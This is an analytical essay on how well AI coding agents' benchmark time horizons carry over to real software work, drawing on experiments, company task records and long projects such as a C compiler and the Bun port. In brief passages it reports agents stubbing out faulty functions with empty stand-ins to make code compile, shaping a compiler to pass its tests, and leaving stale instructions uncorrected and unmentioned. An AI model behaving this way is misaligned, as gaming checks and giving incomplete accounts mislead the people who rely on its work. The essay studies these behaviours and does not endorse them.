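| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

In one sequence of tasks, an agent's error spread from one task to the next. The first task was to make a library that reads lists of code changes accept them as plain text. The agent split the text into lines and lost the line endings, so the hidden tests failed. In the next task, it found its own faulty logic, reused it in a second place and failed again. The same agent solved this second task when it started from the developers' version of the code.

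Many of the inherited failures were cruder than this. In 28% of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the next attempt started from unfinished work. Another 26% involved missing or mismatched names, which can happen when the agent builds a working feature but gives it a different interface from the one the developers' tests use. When the inherited code ran but gave wrong results, agents still did 4.4 points worse on the new task.

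These failures wouldn't raise the ratio, because tests can reveal all of them. If the code were harder to change, that would have shown up in the second row of the table, where the difference is small. After removing tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, Pan and colleagues rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point on the measure that requires all tests to pass. For the new task alone, the confidence interval still includes a loss of up to 3.8 points, which could add up over dozens of changes.

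The inherited changes were also small. The developers' versions changed a median of 17 lines, and the median project had 1,744 lines. Two such changes make up about 2% of the code, which is too little to test what happens in a program that agents have mostly written.

A defect can also pass the tests at first and cause trouble later. In a scheduling library, an agent had to make old code run on Python 3. The developer defined the outdated names once for the whole file, whereas the agent replaced them only where the task required it. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. By the third change, the file contained newer code from the project's history that relied on the developer's definitions. When that code was combined with the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed. The accumulating-defects model depends on hidden defects like this one, although in a real project whoever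 added the newer code would probably have noticed the undefined names immediately.

### Experiments with clean and messy code

A stronger test of hard-to-change code is to make a whole program messier without changing what it does. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) did this to three programs and cleaned up three others, which gave them a clean and a messy version of each. In the largest program they made messier, a code analyser flagged 94 problems before the change and 2,825 after. They wrote 33 tasks, mostly where the two versions differed most, and had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each task ten times per version.

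The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. On clean code, however, it used 7% fewer input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The reduction in tokens came mainly from tasks that spanned several modules, where input tokens fell by 11%. In tasks centred on one very complicated function, clean code did not reduce token use, because the clean-up had spread the same logic over more places.

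Pass rates were already above 90%, which left little room for clean code to raise them. The difference between the two versions of a program ranged from 6.5 points in favour of the messy one to 5 points in favour of the clean one, so the average could hide a modest effect. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser and would gain from evidence that clean code improves pass rates, so their finding of no improvement is more convincing.

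Accumulated defects seem to affect weaker models more. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) had six models refactor short Python programs from programming contests and checked whether the programs still passed their tests. They graded the original code with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls with deep nesting, duplication and similar problems.

| Model or agent | Tests still pass: healthy code | Tests still pass: unhealthy code |
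|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% |

The five mid-sized models, including two not shown, had statistically significant differences of 8.6 to 15.1 points. For Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of healthy code, with a confidence interval from 7.1 points in favour to 1.6 points against. The Sonnet comparison used 1,000 programs instead of 5,000, so the true difference could be nearly as large as Qwen's.

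Borg and colleagues compared existing programs and didn't deliberately degrade any of them, so the unhealthy programs may be easier to break because they solve harder problems rather than because their code is untidy. All the programs had between 60 and 120 lines, which removes most of the effect of size but not of difficulty. Several of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric.

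These experiments suggest that messy code makes capable agents do some extra work but rarely makes them fail. If that also holds for newer models, later failures caused by hard-to-change code contribute little to a growing ratio. Such code could still contribute if reviewers refuse to merge it.

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) reports that Cursor, an AI code editor, sped up development in open-source projects in the short term and made their code more complex in the long term. A team may adopt such a tool just as it begins an ambitious expansion, which would raise both speed and complexity anyway, so the result depends on a comparison with similar projects that didn't adopt it. The added complexity would also support the accumulating-defects model only if it made later changes fail or led maintainers to reject them.

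*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked agents' pull requests in real projects after maintainers merged them. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. An average over all agents can therefore change from year to year only because developers switch products.

### Whether clean-up keeps pace with new work

Defects compound only if they stay in the code. A maintainer who receives a clumsy patch can ask for a revision, and an agent can spend an hour cleaning up the code before it adds the next feature. If these steps reliably remove the defects, the remaining drawback is the extra work.

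How much this matters for the trend depends on how the extra work grows. Suppose that clean-up always succeeds in making the code acceptable, but is itself work of ordinary difficulty. If it adds a fixed share $s$ to every task, then

$$R=\frac{H}{1+s}$$

METR's reviewers estimated repair time at roughly a third of the original working time. If that ratio stayed constant, the real horizon would be 75% of the measured one at every date, as in the constant-factor model.

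Clean-up could instead grow with the square of task length, for example because each new part of a program may conflict with every earlier part. If $L$ is the task length at which clean-up takes as long as the original work, then

$$R+\frac{R^2}{L}=H\qquad\text{so}\qquad\frac{H}{R}=1+\frac{R}{L}$$

With $L$ at eight hours, a measured horizon of one hour gives a real horizon of 54 minutes, one of eight hours gives 4.9 hours, and one of 64 hours gives 19 hours. The ratio of measured to real horizon rises from 1.1 to 1.6 to 3.4. The real horizon $R$ has no upper limit, but eventually it takes twice as long to double as the measured horizon $H$ does.

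Deng and colleagues counted the agents' working steps in both modes, which provides the best available evidence on how effort grows. Early in a series, agents needed slightly more steps in continuous mode than on the same milestones in isolation. Towards the middle they needed about 17% fewer, because they already knew the code. Later the number rose again as they spent more time debugging, and near the end some agents edited frantically while others gave up. Rising effort late in a series fits the second equation better than the first. However, the count includes all work, not just repairs, and agents that give up lower it.

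Pan and colleagues found that, on tasks agents solved from both starting points, the agents used only about 3% more tokens when they started from their own code. But each agent had inherited at most two small changes, and the comparison leaves out every case in which bad code made the agent fail.

Agents also tend to work around a fault instead of removing it. When earlier tests were failing, they ended with all tests passing only 1.9% of the time, although they couldn't see those tests and hadn't been asked to fix anything. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes similar behaviour with outdated instructions, such as the location of a folder that no longer exists. Agents followed the outdated location in 133 runs and found the right one in 130 of them, mostly by searching. They then finished the task without correcting the file, so the next agent would have to search again. They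 mentioned where the wrong path had come from in only two runs, which makes the fault hard for a person to find.

When someone asks for clean-up, the results depend on how specific the request is. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) cites large-scale studies in which agents' refactoring consisted mostly of superficial edits such as renaming variables. Claude Code behaved this way in the experiment by Borg and colleagues. Among the unhealthy programs that still passed their tests after refactoring, it improved the CodeHealth of 25% and worsened that of 13%. Sonnet 4.5, the same model without the agent program, improved 82%, but it broke 16% of the unhealthy programs it refactored, compared with 5% for Claude Code. The researchers had prevented Claude Code from running commands, so it couldn't test its changes. An agent that can run tests might make more substantial changes and break fewer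 programs.

Trivedi and Schmitt gave their cleaning agents a list of every problem the analyser had flagged and had them rerun the tests after each module. The agents removed 72% to 88% of the problems in three large programs, but complexity per line fell by only 5% to 9%, and a few of the largest functions and classes were left unchanged. This kind of clean-up works well on faults that a tool can list, but oversized functions like those that grew over successive checkpoints in *SlopCodeBench* are harder to fix this way.

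Developers who work with agents every day build clean-up into their routine. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses published accounts by practitioners, three of whom say they hand mechanical refactoring to their agents. One account puts refactoring at about 20% of working time, which corresponds to an $s$ of 0.25. This single estimate can't show whether the share stays fixed as a project grows, but a stable figure over several years would be good evidence that it does.

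Less is known about AI reviewers. According to Trivedi and Schmitt, a study by Salim and colleagues found that the review phase used 59% of all tokens in ChatDev, a system of cooperating agents running on GPT-5. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that the health of the code predicted how many tokens an AI reviewer used on 465 pull requests written by agents. If reviews use more tokens as code deteriorates, their share of the effort will rise over a long project. Neither result shows how many defects the reviewers remove or whether a maintainer would then accept the code.

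More attempts don't necessarily improve an agent's score. OpenHands allows an agent up to 3,000 steps per milestone and restarts it when it stops, so it can retry many times. GPT 5.3-Codex ran for 19 hours in OpenHands, compared with 8 hours in OpenAI's own agent program, and scored slightly lower (26.5% compared with 28.9%). Opus 4.6 took almost three times as long in OpenHands as in Claude Code and scored slightly higher (38.0% compared with 36.3%). The programs also differ in other ways, and the agents had no reviewer to tell them what was wrong. Retrying after specific criticism from a maintainer could be far more effective.

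### Whether agents need readable code

Maintainers reject clumsy code largely because people will have to read it. This objection may matter less if agents do the reading instead. Cao (2026) takes this idea furthest in *Agentic Software*, arguing that code will become something agents write for one purpose and then throw away. Nobody would need to maintain it, and a low acceptance rate would reflect outdated standards.

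The experiments support a weaker version of this claim. Sonnet 4.6 passed as many tests on messy code as on clean code, and agents' earlier changes that passed their tests were about as good a basis for new work as the developers' own. People may also cope better than expected. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* summarises another experiment by Borg's group, in which people extended code that others had written with or without AI help. The health of the resulting code didn't differ significantly between the two.

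Some of what helps people also helps agents, though. When agents cleaning up code replaced two functions of several hundred lines each with short ones that called named helpers, Claude Code needed 35% fewer input tokens for a task in that part of the program. It could search for the right helper by name instead of reading everything. Meaningful names also help models understand code. Trivedi and Schmitt cite work by Le and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code fell from 87% to 59% when meaningless names replaced the original ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may depend less on names.

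Throwing code away works for a one-off data analysis but less well for a library whose users rely on its exact behaviour, because a rewrite has to reproduce that behaviour, including the parts no test covers. Cao acknowledges that the results of continuous development are a serious limitation and lists agents' neglect of long-term consequences among the causes.

If agents take over more maintenance, projects may relax some of their rules, and the conditional acceptance rate would rise even if the code were no better. The real horizon would jump relative to the measured one, and someone comparing the two over several years could mistake this for technical progress. But METR's maintainers also rejected patches that broke other code or didn't properly fix the reported problem, and those faults matter just as much if the next maintainer is an agent.

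## Whether success on real work keeps pace with benchmark success

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes ordinary programming work hard. A colleague's request may be vague, other people may change the code while the agent is working on it, and the agent has no script to check whether it has finished. If agents handle these conditions worse on longer tasks, the real horizon will fall behind the measured one even if their code is tidy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence.

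### Messy tasks in METR's original suite

Kwa and colleagues looked for such a gap in their 2025 data. They listed 16 "messiness" factors that they expected to be more common in real work than in benchmarks and to make tasks harder for agents. Examples include a limited number of guesses, an environment that changes while the agent works, mistakes it can't undo, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors applied to each of the longer tasks, and a task's messiness score is the number of factors that applied.

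The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, each extra point lowered the agents' average success rate by about eight percentage points. If this effect holds near an agent's horizon and $\beta$ is 1, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is about a third of its value at average messiness for tasks three points messier than average, and about an eighth for tasks that score 8.

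The penalty for messiness didn't seem to grow as models improved, at least on tasks shorter than an hour. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on those tasks rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier part of the suite. A constant proportional penalty would have meant a smaller rise on the messier tasks. If agents had always succeeded half as often on them, for example, the rise would have been only 20 points.

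This trend holds across models, but it was measured with automatic scores. The messier tasks came from the same suite as the others and had the same kind of scoring, so any faults in the code that the scoring missed went undetected. The factor that came closest to a maintainer's concerns was "implicit generalizability", which applied when a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its purpose, but only if the scoring checked for that. The analysis therefore suggests that difficult working conditions shorten the measured horizon by a fairly steady proportion, but it provides no evidence about the conditional acceptance rate $q$.

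Messiness is also hard to measure. Kwa and colleagues chose messiness factors partly because the models of the time struggled with them, so the penalty may be smaller for later models. In a side experiment, they took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the request vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original request mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more broadly.

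One small part of the study used six tasks from METR's own pull requests, and METR scored the agents' solutions by hand, as a reviewer would. One task was to add simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor in 93, while three models from 2024 failed in all of about 30 attempts. Six tasks provide some evidence about the level of success on real work, but not about its trend. Different maintainers' scores for the same work correlated at about 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors, so graders who don't know a project may be poor substitutes for its maintainers.

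### Greenblatt's estimates

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that agents' horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite. The gap didn't seem to him to be growing rapidly. He also thought that agents' "taste" and "judgment", meaning their ability to make sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious, were quite bad in many domains and were improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks. In his experience, poor taste in software engineering seemed to be a major bottleneck on code quality, even when the request was very precise.

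These are informed guesses. Greenblatt gave the first in a parenthesis, without data, and based the second largely on running agents on his own big projects. He had also recently raised a related guess, the ratio of horizons on easily checked tasks to those on METR's suite, from about four to around 20.

The two estimates seem to conflict, since slowly improving judgement should make the gap grow. But the growth would be hard to notice at first. One explanation Greenblatt considers is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the initial stage of training on a huge body of text, and that pretraining progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Suppose the acceptance half-length $D$ follows pretraining and doubles every 8 to 12 months, while $H$ doubles every four months. A ratio $H/R$ of 2 then rises to about 2.5 after four months, which someone relying on impressions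 would still call "a factor of 2 or 3". After a year it is between 3.8 and 5. Greenblatt also expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, in which case judgement might catch up.

### OpenAI's records of its researchers' tasks

The most detailed public data on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have taken. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several length groups, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved at least one intervention by a person.

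In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used the same chart to argue that real AI research is far harder than benchmarks suggest. Without human help, the agents succeeded on 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes. He estimated that their 80% horizon, the task length at which they would succeed 80% of the time, was roughly 15 minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam also noted that July's results were similar to those for the full seven months.

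That similarity is weak evidence that success had stopped rising. Researchers used agents far more in the summer than in January, so an average over all tasks would mostly reflect recent ones. If the number of tasks had doubled every month, July would account for about half of them, and the overall average would be close to July's even if success had risen a good deal.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update to the September report of the same name, gives figures that allow a better test. Between March and October, the estimated rate of unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table shows the results of a logistic curve drawn through each month's two figures, with the two groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

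| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |

Whether real work kept pace with benchmarks therefore depends on the success rate required. Horizons measured on benchmarks were doubling roughly every four months. On real work, OpenAI's researchers found that horizons grew about that fast at 35% success, slightly slower at 50%, and hardly at all at 80%. The 80% result is the least certain because it extrapolates to 15-minute tasks from curves based on tasks of two hours or more. In his later post, though, Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. He put that horizon at 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and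 for faults in the agents' tools.

Those allowances matter a great deal at the 80% threshold. Suppose that unclear requests and broken tools cap success at 88% however short the task, and that success otherwise follows METR's curve with $\beta$ equal to 1. The 80% horizon is then a tenth of the 50% horizon that the agent would have without the cap. If the cap falls to 85%, it is a sixteenth. That three-point drop, which might come from researchers giving vaguer instructions to agents they have learned to trust, cancels two thirds of a doubling in the horizon. METR's tasks are well specified, so they would hardly show this effect. For a fair comparison, we would need to know how often a human colleague, given the same short requests and no chance to ask questions, would do what the researcher wanted.

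The success rate on the longer group of tasks rose from 57% of the shorter group's rate in March to 76% in October. If failures that the classifier can detect were accumulating over long tasks faster than agents were learning to avoid them, this percentage should have fallen.

The classifier can also miss hidden defects, because it counts only faults that appear in the records it examines and didn't review the code as a maintainer would. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial work to correct. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно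 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that staff still rated themselves above the agents at judging code quality. If such faults are more common in longer tasks, and the classifier counts those tasks as successes, the real 50% horizon is shorter than 2.2 hours and may be growing more slowly than the table suggests.

### Which tasks people give to agents

OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and their choices changed during the year. Infobae notes that the company warned this shift, rather than better models, may explain part of the improvement since March.

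The effect could be large because success varies widely by type of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. OpenAI reported that monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew notably between January and August. If monitoring went from 10% to 30% of the tasks in a length group, and agents succeeded at 25% of everything else, the group's success rate would rise from 30% to 41% even if the agents did not improve.

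Researchers' choices about what to delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Someone who doesn't trust an agent with a two-day project may do the planning and split the work into eight small requests, which are recorded as eight short tasks, most of them successful. Once the same person trusts the agent with the whole project, it is recorded as one long task with a much higher chance of failure. The success rate on long tasks could therefore stay level, or even fall, while agents get better.

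One way to separate these effects would be to track success by task length within a single type of work. The published success rates by type of work mostly lack that breakdown, and they cover very different activities, only some of which produce code that anyone has to maintain. An agent that monitors a training run and correctly raises an alarm leaves no technical debt, so rising success at monitoring has little to do with whether maintainers would accept more code.

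Other companies have released less. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam used the chart to derive an 80% horizon of about nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it shows how success rates vary with task length but not how they change over time. Naam wrote that, as of November 2026, Anthropic had published nothing as detailed. Anthropic's chart of AI research and development tasks classifies Claude's role in the work. According to Naam, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none autonomously. The chart doesn't give success rates by task length, and a model's share of the work can grow for many reasons besides a higher success rate.

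### Why the company gap looks so large

In his November post, Naam calculated that benchmarks overstate the 80% horizon by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, far more than Greenblatt's factor of two or three. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons, which METR hadn't measured, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. He used a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index.

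The gap at 50% success is smaller. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, 14 times the 51 minutes from OpenAI's March figures. The two figures are for different models, but both companies were near the frontier.

Much of that factor may reflect differences in how well people know the code, rather than the quality of the agents' work. METR bases its task lengths on how long newcomers to the code take, and on its own pull requests they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer twelve hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the code, as seems natural for work inside a company, March's 51 minutes falls within that range, and familiarity would be enough to explain the whole factor without hidden defects. Greenblatt's lower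 figure would make sense if he had already allowed for the difference in familiarity. The range of 5 to 18 comes from only four tasks, so it can't support a precise correction.

The correction probably changes with task length, which matters for the trend. A newcomer spends much of the extra time learning how the project works, and part of that time is the same however long the task is. If learning the project takes an hour, a job that takes a maintainer five minutes takes a newcomer 65 minutes, but an eight-hour job takes nine hours. Kwa and colleagues' few cases fit this pattern. Contractors were 14 to 19 times slower on the five-minute tasks and about five and a half times slower on the one that took a maintainer 20 minutes, although the contractor's solution to that one scored poorly.

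This complicates any comparison of doubling times. As horizons lengthen, an hour of newcomers' time corresponds to more of a maintainer's time, so a horizon in maintainers' hours should double faster than the same horizon in newcomers' hours. Familiarity alone should therefore have made OpenAI's 50% horizon double faster than METR's, but it doubled slightly more slowly. A widening gap between benchmark and real-world success could explain part of this discrepancy, as could a changing mix of tasks, which might have a larger effect.

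### Merged code and time saved

Records of merged code avoid one weakness of OpenAI's figures, because someone has accepted every change in them. Epoch AI focused on 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged pull request, and Epoch AI added up the median estimates for each contributor on each working day. The share of those days with more than 24 hours' worth of work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later.

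Accepted output per person has grown, but that doesn't necessarily mean agents succeed on longer tasks. A day's total can come from many small changes made by several agents working in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The records also leave out attempts that the engineers threw away, so they don't give a success rate, and they don't show how much correction came before each merge.

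The estimates might count some defects as output. The AI judges had to estimate how long it would take to write exactly the code that the project merged, considering its difficulty as well as its size, but a needless second copy of a complicated function could still make a change look like more work. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

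A randomised experiment should deal with such problems better. METR ran one in which open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. In early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, ten of the same developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. These times include any checking and cleanup the developers thought necessary, so the change is a sign that better agents helped with real work while measured horizons were also growing fast.

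But METR (2026) considers the follow-up unreliable, again because of how people chose their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided listing issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which agents help most, whereas OpenAI's records may contain too many of them. Both distortions can grow as agents improve. Some developers also said that using AI affected the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. In those cases, the times with and without AI are not for equally good code, and METR had no independent reviewer to measure the difference.

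## Very long projects built against strong tests

On some programming projects with an easy, thorough way to check the result, agents have finished work that would take people months or years. Under Ord's half-life model, that looks almost impossible. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and an agent makes a mistake in 1% of them. If every mistake is fatal, the agent has a 0.004% chance of finishing. If running tests as it goes lets it find and repair 99.9% of its mistakes, the chance is 99%. A longer project then takes more work, because there is more to repair, but it needn't be much more likely to fail.

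### Whether horizons grow ever faster

Greenblatt argues in a post for Redwood Research that error recovery makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last, at least on easy-to-verify software tasks that need no new ideas. His reasoning follows from the earlier formula, in which repairing a share $c$ of visible mistakes multiplies $H$ by $1/(1-c)$. Raising $c$ from 50% to 75% doubles the horizon, but the next doubling requires a rise of only 12.5 percentage points, and the one after that about six. If $c$ rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon becomes infinite when $c$ reaches 100%.

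Greenblatt believes that growth on these tasks is already faster than exponential. He estimated that the 50% horizon in March 2026 was between a month and several years, if agents can spend about as much as a person would cost, and expected it to reach years to decades by the end of 2026. But he expected the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. A working year is about 250 times as long as a working day, whereas on METR's curve with $\beta$ equal to 1, the 50% horizon is only nine times the 90% horizon. Greenblatt thinks the gap is wider because success depends mostly on which task the agent gets, and much less on luck within a task. An agent can therefore recover from nearly everything on one year-long project and still get stuck on a different week-long one.

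The argument also needs the last few mistakes to be no harder to repair than the first. If each halving of the unrepaired share takes equally long, the horizon grows at an ordinary exponential rate. Repairs can cause new mistakes, too. If each repair introduces $b$ new mistakes on average, then clearing one original mistake takes

$$\frac{1}{1-b}$$

repairs in total. That is two repairs if $b$ is 0.5 and ten if $b$ is 0.9. If $b$ reaches 1, the agent never finishes, however good its tests are. As a program becomes larger and more tangled, $b$ could well rise.

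In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reports that near the end of the project his agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones. He introduced stricter automatic checks on every change, which helped, but new features and fixes still frequently broke existing functions. He also failed to remove several of the compiler's limitations, and concluded that the program had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

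Another objection is that these long tasks are many short ones combined. If a project consists of 1,000 half-hour pieces, each with its own tests, it takes a person 500 hours, but the agent only has to do one half-hour piece at a time. Finishing it would show little about whether the agent could finish a 500-hour project in which every part depends on the others. Greenblatt himself says a core question is how much software requires someone to understand the whole, and he considers distributed systems and algorithm-heavy programs harder to build piece by piece.

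The compiler project offers some support for this. As long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each of Carlini's 16 agents could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and the agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. They made progress again only after Carlini built a harness that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' own compiler, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. Some of the trouble came from running 16 agents at once, though, and a single agent might have completed the task more slowly.

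Splitting the work into pieces can't fully explain the result, because someone has to choose the pieces. The agents designed most of the compiler's architecture themselves, and its parts had to work together.

Greenblatt also tried his setup on an AI research task where results were easy to check but the starting point was already well optimised. The agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, compared with months' progress on his software projects. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding promising ideas, which a test can't supply even though it can show that a change didn't help.

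### How much the agents did and how much people did

The public cases differ in what the agents had to build. Greenblatt gave agents two programs that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years to complete. Carlini's agents wrote their C compiler in the language Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, Sumner's widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. One is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code.

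| Project | Estimated human work | Agents' time and cost | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's two programs | 3–12 months completed | not stated | 1–2 hours of written guidance, then reminders |
| C compiler, 100,000 lines | no estimate | 2 weeks, just under $20,000 | designing tests and the working environment |
| Bun, 535,496 lines of Zig | 3 engineers for a year | 11 days, about $165,000 | 3 hours of planning, then close monitoring |
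| gotree | 2–17 weeks | 14 hours, $251 | none during the run |

Only *MirrorCode* counts failures as well as successes. The other three are individual projects, and people are more likely to publish projects that go well, so these three can't establish a 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on MirrorCode, at 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. One attempt at a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the benchmark's developers as finding rapid improvement.

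Opus 4.7's work on gotree would take 80 to 680 hours of human labour, or 7 to 57 times METR's 12-hour horizon for the preceding model, Opus 4.6. Greenblatt's estimate that horizons on such tasks are about 20 times longer falls inside that range. But this is one program, and the top of the range is three doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. Models have also probably seen the original source code in training. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they did, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

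The hours in the table understate what people contributed, because they leave out the work of making success easy to check. Bun's developers already had a language-independent test suite with over a million assertions (individual checks). Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, and wrote new tests whenever he saw a new kind of mistake. Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well among the requirements for repeating the port.

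Monitoring also mattered. In Sumner's work on Bun, one agent wrote each change and at least two others looked only for reasons it might be wrong. When he asked the agents to get every part to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. This stopped a few hours after he changed the reviewing agents' instructions. Greenblatt had to remind his agents to keep going, because they tended to treat the work as finished before attempting serious improvements.

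All three public cases also had a working program that could supply right answers. *MirrorCode* agents can run the original program on any input. Bun's agents had the Zig version, and Carlini's compiler had GCC for the kernel. Someone building a new product has no such reference and must decide what the right behaviour is, often after users have tried an early version. The evidence for horizons of months therefore comes mostly from rebuilding existing software, and Greenblatt also found that current agents are particularly good at this.

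### What happened after the tests passed

The C compiler has had the most independent scrutiny. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build Linux and several other large programs. Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler, read the code and found a sound textbook structure, comparable to the early work of a strong undergraduate team (Lattner, 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). However, several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, and he expected the compiler to work poorly on programs unlike those in its tests.

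Regehr (2026) checked this with two tools from his research group that generate random C programs and look for wrong results. In an earlier trial by others, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr reduced each failure he found to a few lines and gave it to a different agent, OpenAI's Codex, to fix. After 11 fixes, neither tool found another error in about 200,000 programs each. With no failures in that many programs, the true error rate on such programs is probably below 1 in 60,000.

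This supports Lattner's warning about the original compiler but weakens the idea that its design was at fault. A few local corrections were enough for the part of C that Regehr's tools cover, though he had thought the compiler might be so specialised for its tests that nobody could make it work more generally. He considered the bugs basic ones that a serious compiler wouldn't contain, and wrote that the program isn't even a useful prototype to people who work on production compilers. He expected more bugs outside the tools' range and didn't judge whether Codex's fixes were well written.

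Most of the later evidence on Bun comes from Sumner. Every test passed on all six platforms before he merged the port in May 2026. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, or roughly one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most involved code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the agents left a temporary value in the code that stores file names. This reduced the maximum from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, and some real projects hit the new limit.

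The team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review and tested Bun's parsers on 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 further changes. Agents write those fixes and people review them. Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes. Anthropic's Claude Code began using the port in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed in July that the copy on his computer contained it. Bun's developers had by then released the Rust version only in their preview channel.

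Sumner reports that the new code feels very similar to the old and that anyone who understands the Zig can understand the Rust. This is plausible because the agents translated the code file by file and kept the design that people had developed over five years. For the same reason, the port provides little evidence about what agents' own designs look like after years of work. Sumner also published this account only eight weeks after the merge, too soon to know how easily the team can extend the code.

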